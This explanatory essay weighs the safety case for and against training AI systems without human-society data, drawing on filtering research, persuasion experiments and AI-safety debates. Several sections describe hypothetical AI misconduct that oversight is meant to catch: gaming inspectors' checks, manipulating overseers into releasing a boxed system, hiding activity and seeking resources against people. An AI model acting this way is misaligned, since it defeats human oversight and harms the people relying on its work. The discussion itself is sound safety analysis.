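# Should an AI system learn from human-society data? What data filtering does to a model's knowledge, values and controllability

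## What does it mean to withhold human-society data from an AI system?

Withholding human-society data from an AI system means building it without some or all of the text in which people record how they live, trade, govern, persuade and think. The idea comes up because the most capable AI systems of the 2020s are, or contain, large language models, programs that acquire their abilities by processing enormous amounts of writing, most of it by people and much of it about people. Some researchers argue that a system would be safer if it knew little about the people around it. Others answer that such a system could not make useful plans or work out what its users want. In practice, withholding data involves a series of decisions that developers make at different stages of building a model.

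### Making a language model

Developers train the model on a body of text called the corpus. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the loss, equal to −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of changeable numbers inside it, to reduce the loss, then repeats the process with more text. The model learns facts about the world because they help it predict text, without anyone entering them by hand. For example, some idea of rain and of shopkeepers helps it continue the sentence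 "The shop doubled the price of umbrellas because".

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training stages in unusual detail, since the Allen Institute for AI released that family of models together with its data and code. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining then used 100 billion tokens of selected text meant to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. The models were then trained on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens to handle long documents. These three stages took about 47 days for the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters.

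Midtraining is a new term without a standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes before defining it as "any intermediate phase". *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it more narrowly as a stage of training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture of text, during which updates to the parameters get smaller. Some papers call this stage annealing.

These stages produce a text predictor. It may answer a question or follow it with five more, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns it into an assistant that responds in a certain style and within certain limits. For Olmo 3 this took about nine days and had three parts: training on example conversations, training on pairs of answers in which one is better, and reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for good answers, such as a correct solution to a mathematics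 problem. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used the first two parts of this process for its own smaller models, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs. Any later training on a small set of examples is called fine-tuning, and outsiders can do it too if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters.

After training, a model's parameters stay fixed, but the model can still read new text, such as a user's prompt, an attached document or web search results. Olmo 3 can read about 65,000 tokens at once, roughly the length of a short novel. Developers can therefore decide separately what a model is trained on and what it can read afterward. A developer can leave every economics textbook out of the training corpus and still let users paste in a chapter, or train on everything and run the finished model on a computer with no outside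 connection. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models without text on dangerous biology and found that the models could still answer questions on the subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

### What counts as human-society data

Human-society data includes material from economics, such as a central bank's report on how households cut their spending when interest rates rise; from logistics, such as a supermarket chain's dispatch log covering the week a drivers' strike emptied the shelves; and from psychology, such as a study of why people keep paying into a failing project. These examples are easy to classify, and a developer could list many more.

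The first difficulty is sorting a real corpus. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used a classifier, a small model that scores or labels documents, to divide cleaned web text into 24 topics. Politics made up 7.9% of the text, finance and business 7.5%, social life and religion 4.8% each, and crime and law 3.1%. Together, these topics made up about 28%, compared with 4.1% for science and technology. The shares depend on how a developer gathers and cleans the pages. In *FLUX* (2026), a web corpus sorted in a similar way, finance and business made up 8.94% and science and technology 7.09%.

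Deleting those five topics would still leave much human-society data in the corpus. Logistics is filed under transportation, psychology has no heading of its own, and mental health shares one with veterinary science. More important, Wettig and colleagues gave each page a single label, for its most prominent topic, so a page on malaria nets that explains why some villagers fish with them counts only as health. They also sorted the pages by format and found that personal blogs made up 22.9% of the text and comment sections 8.3%. Format was nearly independent of topic, and people boast, complain and take sides even in blogs and comment threads about graphics cards.

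Sources outside the ordinary web also contain information about human society. Academic documents made up 13.6% of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, and code made up 6.9%. A paper on a vaccine may report who refused it and why. A payroll program contains tax law and the rules on parental leave, and its comments often include a programmer's opinion of both. A chainsaw manual includes warnings about the ways people misuse chainsaws.

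Small traces of this kind can matter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, learned some basic French from English training documents, a few of which contained a phrase or two of French. Whether a model could develop an understanding of bargaining, for example, from equally small traces is an open question, but the GPT-2 case suggests that removing the documents mainly about a subject may not be enough to remove a model's knowledge of it.

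A model trained on such material builds a human model, which is whatever inside an AI system lets it predict what people will do, believe or approve of. The AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant, whose essay *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) is the starting point for much of the dispute, apply the term to anything from a full imitation of human thinking to a system that only predicts whether a person would say yes or no to a described outcome. Withholding human-society data is a way of trying to prevent a human model from forming, but it can fail because, as Kumar and Garrabrant remark, even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer.

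### What a developer can do with a document

The simplest option is to keep human-society data, but this still involves selecting what to include. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 9.7 billion after removing spam, adult sites, non-English pages and many duplicates. Developers then decide how often each kind of page should appear in the training data.

With that last decision, a developer can come close to withholding data without intending to. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of topics and used the results to predict the best mixture for each of two common tests. For the first, an examination in academic and professional subjects, the predicted best mixture raised science and technology from 4.1% to 26.3% of the text, nearly the most the search allowed, and cut social life, which covers family, friends and community,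 from 4.8% to 0.1%. For the second, which tests how well a model predicts the continuation of everyday situations, it raised social life to 6.1% and cut science and technology to 2.3%. A developer who cared only about examination scores would therefore discard almost all the text on social life, for reasons unrelated to safety.

Data filtering means deliberately removing documents from the training data because of what they contain. O'Brien and colleagues used a blocklist of words to flag documents, and sent every document with two or more of those words to a classifier. In their stricter version, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They also noted that several leading AI companies had mentioned filters of their own, but none had said precisely what it removed or how it judged the result.

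Masking applies to parts of a document, so a useful page with two unwanted sentences can stay in the corpus. Rathi and Radford tried two forms. In the first, the training program ignores the loss on the unwanted tokens, which remain in the model's context although the model isn't trained to predict them. In the second, a placeholder replaces the tokens, so they never appear in the model's input.

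A developer can also rewrite a document to add context. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages this way, producing over 100 billion tokens. One of the original pages is a bare web page showing a souvenir postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and how it was connected to racism.

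The remaining option is to keep the existing text and add text of another kind. Tice and colleagues had other models write millions of documents in which AI systems face a tempting choice and behave well, and mixed them in at about 1% of the training text.

Only dropping and masking withhold data from a model. Rewriting and adding data have other purposes. A model that has processed the rewritten Duluth page still has the facts about Duluth, and adding stories about honest machines doesn't remove the stories about dishonest ones.

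Text that a developer removes from pretraining can come back in midtraining, so O'Brien and colleagues filtered both. Post-training data is harder to clean for anyone who wants a system ignorant of society, because example conversations are full of people asking for things and getting answers meant to suit them, and in that sense are human-society data themselves.

### Knowledge and propensity

Knowledge is what a person or a model can state or do, and propensity is what they tend to do when free to choose. A fraud detective and a swindler both know how to run a confidence trick, but only the swindler uses that knowledge to cheat people. Someone who has never heard of the trick may still be ready to lie for money, if clumsily, whenever the chance comes up.

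Researchers measure knowledge and propensity in different ways. For knowledge, they mostly use exams, which need care because a model can sometimes find the right answer from patterns in the options. On the multiple-choice biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used, always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, where blind guessing would score 25%, so they set aside the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. For propensity, Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions. In one of them, the model is designing its own successor and can either build in the goals that its developers specified or secretly make the successor loyal to itself. The answers show which action the model picks in a written scenario for a character introduced as an AI assistant, but the percentages don't establish what a system would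 do with real tools.

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering can suppress precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not propensities such as abusiveness, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. If they are right, a developer who deletes every description of a confidence trick may get a model that cannot explain the trick but is no more honest than before.

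### Three questions in one dispute

People who disagree about whether an AI system should learn from human-society data are usually disagreeing about several questions at once. One is what the system needs to know, which depends on its job. The hard cases are planning AIs, systems that choose a course of action for a goal in the world, such as a transit network or a supply chain. Kumar and Garrabrant use the example of a new city's transit network, and concede that it is difficult even to state the task without modelling the people who will ride the trains.

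Another question is what developers can keep from an AI system. This is an engineering problem, and the answer depends on how well the filters work, how much the model can infer from the remaining text, what post-training adds back, and whether the finished system can look up what was filtered out.

Whether ignorance makes the system safer depends largely on controllability, which is how far people can check, limit, correct and stop what a system does. A transit planner is controllable to the extent that engineers can find flaws in its proposed timetables, keep it away from the live signals, change its instructions and have the change hold, and switch it off. Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about checking, because a planner that understands its inspectors might learn to please them instead of designing good railways.

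Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A planner might not need psychology, but it might be impossible to filter psychology out of its corpus. Or the filter might work perfectly and leave a planner that is easy to switch off but closes the only bus line to a hospital, because nothing in its data suggested that anyone would mind. People also carelessly apply evidence about one question to another. The experiments of O'Brien and colleagues concern what developers can keep from a model, and they cover only a narrow part of biology, which a list of technical terms can largely pick out, whereas no comparable list exists for what people want from each other.

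## Why would anyone want a capable AI to know little about people?

The philosopher David Chalmers gave an early argument for keeping a capable AI ignorant of people in 2010, while discussing how to contain machines far more intelligent than their makers. An obvious precaution is to build such machines inside a virtual world and watch how they behave before giving them access to the real one. Chalmers called the ideal form of this a "leakproof" singularity, where "singularity" means the burst of progress that might follow once machines can design better machines. The people watching are the weak point, because a system that understood human psychology could work out what to tell them to get them to let it out, perhaps that it had a cure for cancer.

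Chalmers concluded that designers would have to keep information from leaking in as well as keep systems from getting out. They should not talk to the system or let it read human texts, and they should remove any quirk of the virtual world that hints at a designer. He thought a vastly superhuman system would get out anyway, but that even imperfect isolation could protect people from the earliest and weakest systems.

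Chalmers was worried about a system that might try to escape. *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Kumar and Garrabrant, gives reasons to keep a system ignorant about people even if it stays where it is and does the job people gave it.

### Why passing an inspection might mean less

In their example, engineers have built a very capable system to design a new city's transit network, but they aren't certain it is safe. They cut it off from the outside world and run it on data from an invented city, then on data from stranger invented cities. Each time, it returns a reasonable-looking network with supporting metrics and arguments. The engineers must now decide whether to build what it proposes for the real city.

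According to Kumar and Garrabrant, how far we can trust a design that looks good depends partly on whether the system that produced it has a model of humans. When engineers judge an AI system's proposal for a transit network, they have limited time and information, so their checks can miss some of what people would want on reflection. If the system knows a lot about tunnels and very little about engineers, a network that looks good to them probably looks good because it is good. If the system also knows what engineers check and what they skip, it may have designed the network to pass their checks, and a bad network that passes may be easier to design than a good one.

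This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. Kumar and Garrabrant compare it to studying for an exam. If a student learns only from past papers instead of learning the material, the mark reflects skill at exams, and as it rises it becomes a worse guide to what the student knows.

They give no figures, so the ones here are invented to make the argument easier to examine. Suppose that 30% of the networks a system proposes are good, and that 90% of the good ones look good to the inspectors. If the system knows little about the inspectors, 10% of the bad networks also look good to them. If it knows them well, that share rises to 60%. The table shows the results for 1,000 proposals. Its last row adds the assumption that the same knowledge of people also makes the system a better designer, so that 70% of its networks are good.

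| What the system knows | Good networks | Good ones that look good | Bad ones that look good | Chance that a good-looking network is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little about the inspectors | 300 | 270 | 70 | 0.79 |
| The inspectors, with no gain in design | 300 | 270 | 420 | 0.39 |
| The inspectors, with a gain in design | 700 | 630 | 180 | 0.78 |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, explains these numbers. Passing inspection multiplies the odds that a network is good by the share of good networks that look good, divided by the share of bad ones that do. This factor is 0.9/0.1, or 9, for the ignorant system and 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, for the system that knows its inspectors. Because that knowledge makes the factor six times smaller, it must also multiply the odds of a good design by six for a network that passes to be as likely to be good as one from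 the ignorant system. That means raising the share of good designs from 30% to 72%.

The argument therefore depends on whether knowledge of people does more to help bad designs pass or to help the system produce good ones. Nobody has measured either effect for the kind of system Kumar and Garrabrant imagine. Their argument is strongest where good design requires little knowledge of people, as with a bridge truss, and weakest where it requires a lot.

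Even in the break-even case, the engineers are worse off in one respect with the knowing but better designer, because their confidence comes almost entirely from their prior belief that it designs well. The inspection raises that confidence only from 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.30 to 0.79 for the ignorant system. If the true share of good designs is still 30%, they are in the middle row of the table without realising it. A second inspection wouldn't solve this. Even if the second team's mistakes were independent of the first's, passing both inspections would raise the chance of a good network to only 0.49 for the system in the middle row, compared with 0.97 for the ignorant system.

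Kumar and Garrabrant admit that keeping a system ignorant of people doesn't remove the problem altogether. Engineers who find a flaw in a network will reject it, adjust the system and run it again, and after enough rounds they may settle on a network whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation and think it is weaker than in-loop optimisation, in which the system itself searches for whatever its model of people predicts they will approve. Engineers might reject a few dozen networks in a year, whereas a system with a model of those engineers could discard thousands before submitting one.

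### What a faulty system could do with a human model

The other arguments are about developers' mistakes. Even with a sound theory of how to build a safe system, developers might implement it badly, and then the system's behaviour would depend on its knowledge in ways they didn't intend. Kumar and Garrabrant would rather such a system knew little about human preferences.

One possible mistake is to encode values wrongly. Suppose developers mean to give a system a limited task but accidentally build one that pursues a goal without limit, and also flip a sign, so that it minimises what they wanted it to maximise. A system meant to solve puzzles would work to leave them unsolved, but one given a detailed account of what people value would work towards whatever people most dread.

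Kumar and Garrabrant say that the very worst outcomes are more likely with a human model, but ordinary catastrophe could still be just as likely without one. A puzzle-solving machine that wanted ever more computers could be lethal without knowing or caring what people like. Chalmers similarly wrote in 2010 that people could not expect to survive in the long run alongside a powerful system that valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence.

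Later writers have taken up the argument about manipulation more than any other. A faulty system might hide what it is doing, break into computers that its developers believe are secure, or talk the developers into something they would otherwise refuse. Each of these is easier for a system that can predict which loopholes people will overlook and how they will react. Kumar and Garrabrant write, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." They mean that a small change could make a system with an accurate human model use that model against people.

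A system that cares about the right things could also be dangerous if its security is poor. If it knows what people value and acts to protect it, a hostile government or criminal gang can threaten to harm those people unless the system cooperates. The same threat would not work on a system that only designs alloys.

Kumar and Garrabrant give less weight to two further concerns. The first is that a detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, in which case running or deleting it would wrong someone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this mind crime. The second is that, because people pursue goals, a system built to predict them might develop internal parts that pursue goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling adds only slightly to this risk.

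They don't claim that these arguments settle the matter, and they list difficulties on the other side, beginning with how anyone would put such a system to good use. But they complain that safety approaches that avoid human modelling are neglected, since most engineering work on AI safety builds in human judgement from the start, for example by having people judge a debate between two AI systems. They also think developers should decide early whether to model humans, because it should be done very well if it's a good idea and not at all if it's a bad one.

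### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) outlines a system based on this idea, called STEM AI after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train it purely on abstract problems in these fields, such as proving theorems or predicting how proteins fold. They would also use transparency tools, which are methods for examining a model's internal workings, to check that it reasoned only about those problems.

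Hubinger expects such an AI to be safer mainly because it would be much less able to trick people without complex models of human behaviour. He also suggests that it would be less likely to develop goals of its own, since modelling an agent may push a system towards becoming one.

Hubinger doesn't think restricting the training data would be enough to make a STEM system safe. He writes that if performance were pushed to its limit, the best STEM systems would probably still seek things that put them at odds with people, because resources and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, including proving theorems. This is why the proposal also needs transparency tools. Even a system that thinks only about its assigned problems might build another system that thinks about other things. Hubinger suggests either preventing the model from searching for ways to reach a goal or making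 sure that any such search stops at the immediate task. He expects either approach to be easier to enforce if the system has no models of humans, but he leaves open which is right.

The proposal could still be very valuable, because Hubinger thinks that cures for major diseases or advances in nanotechnology might bring larger economic gains than any other use of advanced AI. However, many people who worry about AI want the first very capable system to help them make the second one safe, and STEM AI is poorly suited to that. Aligning an AI system means making it pursue what people want, and a system can't work on this problem without thinking about people. The reason to trust STEM AI is that it doesn't think about people, so assigning it alignment research would remove that reason. In Hubinger's comparison, STEM AI is the only one of the 11 proposals with this defect.

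The system's success could also make the world less safe. If it produced much better computer hardware, for example, people could build powerful AI more easily without knowing any better how to control it. Hubinger suggests using the system to develop technology that might help indirectly, such as emulating a human brain in a computer, but he is unsure this would work. The proposal therefore makes most sense as a way to gain time or wealth for someone who already has a plan for using them.

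### Garrabrant and Shah on telling help from manipulation

In 2019, Garrabrant and Kumar called modelling "close" to manipulation. Garrabrant later explained the danger of human models differently, in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, held in February and published in August 2021. He now said that the closeness that mattered was how hard it is for an overseer to tell the two apart. He still thought that a system that models people might slide into manipulating them, but this was no longer his main point.

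Garrabrant thought that with about twenty years of serious work, researchers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system models people to help them or to manipulate them. For example, an AI transit planner might predict how an inspector will react to a station closure in order to prepare a clear explanation or to get the closure through unnoticed, and the prediction could be the same in both cases. If Garrabrant is right, overseers could one day enforce a ban on thinking about people, because any sign of a human model would count as a violation, but they could not check compliance with a rule that permitted only well-meant thoughts about people.

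Shah agreed that overseeing a system gets harder as its task gets closer to manipulation, but he was much more hopeful about oversight in general. He also thought that what a system learns about people depends mainly on its task. He said at first that a physics system could learn from human feedback and still know little about humans.

Garrabrant objected that many safety methods have people oversee a system's reasoning as well as mark its answers. Shah agreed, and said more generally that feedback on results can be nearly independent of people, since a proof is either valid or not, but feedback on reasoning probably can't be. No one has a standard for good reasoning that is independent of human judgement, so the system will pick up information about the people who judge it. Using a figure he said he had made up, Shah guessed that such feedback might multiply the human information in a physics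 system by ten, but add perhaps 1% to a sales or marketing system, which would already contain a lot of it.

Shah drew the opposite conclusion from this point. If overseeing a system's reasoning teaches it about people, then a developer who insists on ignorance has to give up oversight that Shah thought might make the system much safer. Without that oversight, a large automated search must find a way for the system to reason, and people may not be able to follow the result. Garrabrant conceded that this danger was real. He said the two approaches carried different kinds of risk and he didn't know which was greater, so researchers should study both. Shah thought the approach with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work, partly because he doubted that a system without human models could do enough useful work.

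They disagreed less about what to do for now. Shah favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing, and he expected a STEM system somewhat more intelligent than people to be the less risky kind. He worried about much more intelligent systems, because one that sought more resources would have a reason to study the people who held them and could learn quickly. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want anyone to rely on such systems forever. They mainly disagree about how well people will be able to inspect a machine's reasoning, and neither could point to an experiment that would settle the question.

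### Does persuasion depend on knowing people?

Researchers can test part of the manipulation argument directly, because they can measure persuasion. If a system needs a good model of people to change their minds, withholding human-society data should make the system less persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, each participant rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included crowd workers, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion 8.2 points more than the crowd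 workers, 5.9 more than the canvassers and 4.6 more than the debaters. Forty-three debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After the coaching, the AI still moved opinion 4.1 points more than they did.

The AI systems were more persuasive than coached debaters, which should worry an engineer who has to question an AI system about its own design, but their lead probably had little to do with insight into the listener. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the average number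 of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making false ones.

Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Members of the same group had already compared facts with psychological technique in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 language models on 76,977 people. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to, such as their age, party and reasons for their view, increased its effect on opinion by only 0.43 points on average. The researchers also told the models to follow one of eight strategies. Telling them to supply facts and evidence worked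 best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on long, sympathetic listening, both depend on understanding the listener, and both did worse than the plain instruction.

Studies disagree about whether tailoring messages to individuals makes AI more persuasive. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would move towards its side were 81.7% higher than in debates between people. Without the details, its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the evidence as divided, and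 *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most studies have used the same message for everyone. The 2025 experiments on British political issues are far larger than the debate study, which is a reason to give them more weight, but their results may not carry over to other subjects.

Persuading people to act seems to work differently from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked language models to get people to sign real petitions. In their second experiment, supplying facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies, though it still raised the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points. Having people plan exactly when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and building up from small commitments to larger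 ones raised it by 20.6. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Knowledge of psychology therefore seems to help, but supplying facts still had about two-thirds of the effect of the combined prompt.

The 2026 study of expert persuaders complicates this a little with a real-money test, in which an AI system talked to people who could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Its instructions were to explain concretely what a donation achieves. This is still factual information, but it concerns the effects of acting rather than the issue itself.

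One result in the 2025 experiments fits Kumar and Garrabrant's argument unusually well. The researchers trained a separate model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, a language model wrote at least 12 replies and the predictor chose one. The predictor is a human model, and using it to choose replies is in-loop optimisation. With open-weight models, this modestly increased persuasion (by 2.3 points) and reduced the share of accurate claims (by 2.2 points). It also made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, then one of the leading commercial models. The gain was much smaller for models that large companies had already refined.

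None of these experiments shows what a system without a model of people could do, because every persuader was a language model trained on large amounts of human writing. When researchers withheld a participant's personal details, the model still had its general knowledge of how people argue and what they find convincing. The AI that wrote at human speed matched some of the best debaters in the world, and it would be surprising if a system that knew nothing about its audience could do the same.

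The results suggest that a system would keep much of its persuasive power even if psychology were removed from its training data. An AI transit planner that had never read about human motives could still send an inspector forty claims about soil, gradients and tunnel costs in ten minutes, some of them false. Limiting how much it may submit, and how fast, might protect the inspector more than filtering its training data would. But the people in these studies were members of the public, and engineers with their own measurements may be harder to sway. Limiting submissions also wouldn't address the other abilities that Kumar and Garrabrant feared, such as hiding activity or predicting which loopholes people will miss, and a persuasion experiment can't measure those.

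## Does a planning AI need economics, logistics and psychology?

In 2019, two years before his conversation with Garrabrant, Shah wrote a long reply to *Thoughts on Human Models*. He accepted its reasoning about danger but rejected its overall argument. He argued that a system without human models necessarily loses much of its usefulness, and that competing developers can't easily accept that loss.

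### Counting bits

Shah starts from everything an AI system could do. People want very little of it, so they have to supply information that picks out the part they want. He measures this information in bits, each of which halves the number of behaviours still open. Suppose a planner has about a million possible bus timetables to choose from. Twenty answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the last bus leaves after midnight or whether buses wait for late trains, would single out the right one, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. A planner with only 12 of the answers would still have 256 timetables left and no grounds for preferring any of them.

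Shah notes that a more formal version would use entropy, which allows for some behaviours being likelier than others. Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all possible timetables, where p is the probability that a timetable is the one people want. A million equally likely timetables give about 20 bits. If the planner is already 99% sure of one timetable and spreads the other 1% evenly over the rest, the entropy is only about 0.28 bits, and the planner has little left to learn.

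Some safety rules supply very few bits of information. One of Shah's examples is "Other things equal, prefer plans with small side effects." He worried that a system would read too much into such a rule. A version strict enough to prevent every catastrophe would probably stop the system from doing anything. He was more hopeful about systems that learn from the current state of the world, which supplies more bits. For example, a path worn across a park is evidence of where people want to walk.

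Shah then argues that a system with a good idea of what people want must understand people very well, so it can model them even if no part of it looks like a model of a person. If developers withhold information about what people want to prevent this, they limit what the system can do. He compares Siri, Apple's voice assistant as it was in 2019, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

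I find this step less secure than the counting.

 

People who understand human needs can supply the necessary information themselves and give the machine only the result. A city council could answer the 20 timetable questions in a memo, and a planner could follow it without knowing why anyone cares about the last bus. Shah allows that a tool working from a formal specification might be an exception of this kind, but he expects such tools to have limited uses. A real transit network involves thousands of choices that nobody thinks to put in a memo, and a planner that knows nothing about people can't infer the missing answers from the ones it has.

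Another commenter on the essay suggested a method that needs fewer bits. People label some transit designs as good or bad, and the system works out many reasonable rules that fit those labels, then picks a design acceptable under all of them. The result may be mediocre, but the commenter thought an acceptable network mattered more than an optimal one. The method fails if people would object to a design for a reason that none of the rules captures.

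Some advocates of restricted systems hope to use one for a "pivotal act", a decisive step that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI and give people time to think. Shah also argued that the system would have to help its owners gain power over everyone else without being able to consider how society would respond. The owners would have to write the plan themselves and use the AI for some narrow contribution, such as a powerful new technology. He thought this would be particularly hard, but admitted that he had little more than intuition to support this view.

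### The chip factory

A similar disagreement came up in December 2022, when a user called Noosphere89 posted *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety. Noosphere89 argued that developers could control everything an AI learned by running it in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment with no clock, network or source of randomness. The condition for the data came from another member, davidad. Developers should supply only inputs that would be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds had built the AI and atoms obeyed the Bohr model, an outdated picture of the atom. Records of a program playing Go against itself would meet this condition.

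Noosphere89 claimed that none of this would reduce performance. One commenter replied that the effect depends on the task: an AI needs no facts about the world to do theoretical mathematics, but it needs physics, chemistry and mammalian biology to cure cancer, and knowledge of human society to win an election. Another imagined two teams, one with an AI that understands people and their technology, economy and language, and one with an AI that knows nothing about them. The second AI might compute just as fast, but it could not do many tasks that the first could.

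Noosphere89 answered that technology was a reasonably safe subject and that developers "might be able to get away with" the economy too, but that the remaining areas were probably too dangerous. Another commenter replied that this contradicts the octopus condition, because the clothing industry would look different if people lived underwater. The commenter added that an AI making faster computer chips would need to know in detail how current factories work, which tools are available and how compilers work. It would also need a description in English of what counts as a working chip, preferably with some discussion of the trade-offs. A more general system would also design the factory, buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. The commenter said that only a few very narrow parts of this work would be the same in another universe. Noosphere89 conceded that this might be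 a big concern, but still wanted to test how much a boxed system could do.

A restricted system could still do some of the work on this list, because people could do the rest. An AI could lay out the circuits while people buy the land and deal with the planning office. But the parts of the job affect each other. The most advanced chips require lithography machines sold only by the Dutch firm ASML, and governments restrict where it may sell them. An AI that didn't know this might design a factory around machines its owners couldn't get. People could tell it about the restrictions, but it would also need to know about the water supply, the local wage for technicians and any lawsuits from neighbours.

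### Logistics

Of the three fields, logistics is where a planner that knows nothing about people can do the most. In the standard vehicle routing problem, a depot supplies a set of customers. Customer i needs a quantity qᵢ, each truck holds at most Q, and driving from i to j costs cᵢⱼ. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if some truck drives directly from i to j, and 0 otherwise. The planner minimises the total cost, Σ cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, while ensuring that exactly one truck visits each customer, every route starts and ends at the depot, and no truck carries more than Q. A single van with 20 stops can visit them in about 2.4 billion billion different orders, so a program that searches well is worth a lot of money, and training it on novels would not improve its search.

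A planning AI can account for some human behavior using numerical data alone. Travel time on a road at five in the afternoon depends on how many other drivers choose it, but a planner can get that time from traffic records without any theory of commuters. Delivery drivers' choices are harder to reduce to a table. In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a competition to predict the order in which experienced drivers make their deliveries, because drivers often depart from the computed route based on what they know, such as where they can park and which customer is never home before noon.

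In 2017, Boston's public schools tried an easy and a hard version of this kind of planning. A team from MIT wrote a program that redrew the school bus routes, and the district ran about 50 fewer buses and saved roughly $5 million. The team then used similar methods to set school start times, aiming to let teenagers sleep later and save money on buses. The new schedule moved the start of some primary schools to 7:15 a.m. Parents were furious, and the district withdrew the plan within weeks.

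When the opening hours were fixed, travel time and the number of buses captured most of what people cared about. Changing the hours also affected childcare, second jobs and who would be home at two in the afternoon. The case shows that someone has to know which numbers in a formal problem people will let a planner change. It doesn't show that the program needed material on psychology, since the officials who approved the plan misjudged parents despite having lived among them all their lives.

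### Economics

In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that planners misunderstand their problem if they treat it as a calculation. Finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic if one mind had all the facts about what people want and what resources exist, but those facts are scattered among millions of people who each know something about their own time and place. One of Hayek's examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers.

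Prices let people use this knowledge without having to share it. When a tin mine fails, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know what happened. A planning AI can likewise choose aluminium over tin because of the price, without knowing anything about miners.

Hayek's argument against central planning doesn't favour either side in the dispute over training data. It counts against a planner that tries to replace markets from inside a sandbox. But training on every book in an economics library wouldn't supply the shipper's knowledge of this week's empty holds. A planner gets that kind of fact from current prices and from asking people.

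A planner that sets prices needs to know how people will respond to them. Suppose a transit agency asks its planner how a 25% fare increase would affect revenue. Some riders would stop riding. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity people buy divided by the percentage change in price. With an elasticity of −0.4, the increase would cut ridership by about 10%, and revenue would rise by about 12.5% (1.25 × 0.90 = 1.125). A planner that knew nothing about riders might assume that they would all keep riding, and forecast a 25% rise in revenue.

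| Assumption about riders | Rides per day | Revenue per day | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reacts | 100,000 | $250,000 | +25% |
| Elasticity of −0.4 | 90,000 | $225,000 | +12.5% |
| Elasticity of −0.8 | 80,000 | $200,000 | 0 |

The planner was missing one number about people. The agency could estimate it from earlier fare rises and enter it, and the planner wouldn't need to read about why people take the bus. Much of economics can be given to a planner as numbers like this, which is the best argument against the claim that a planner needs a large body of text on human behaviour.

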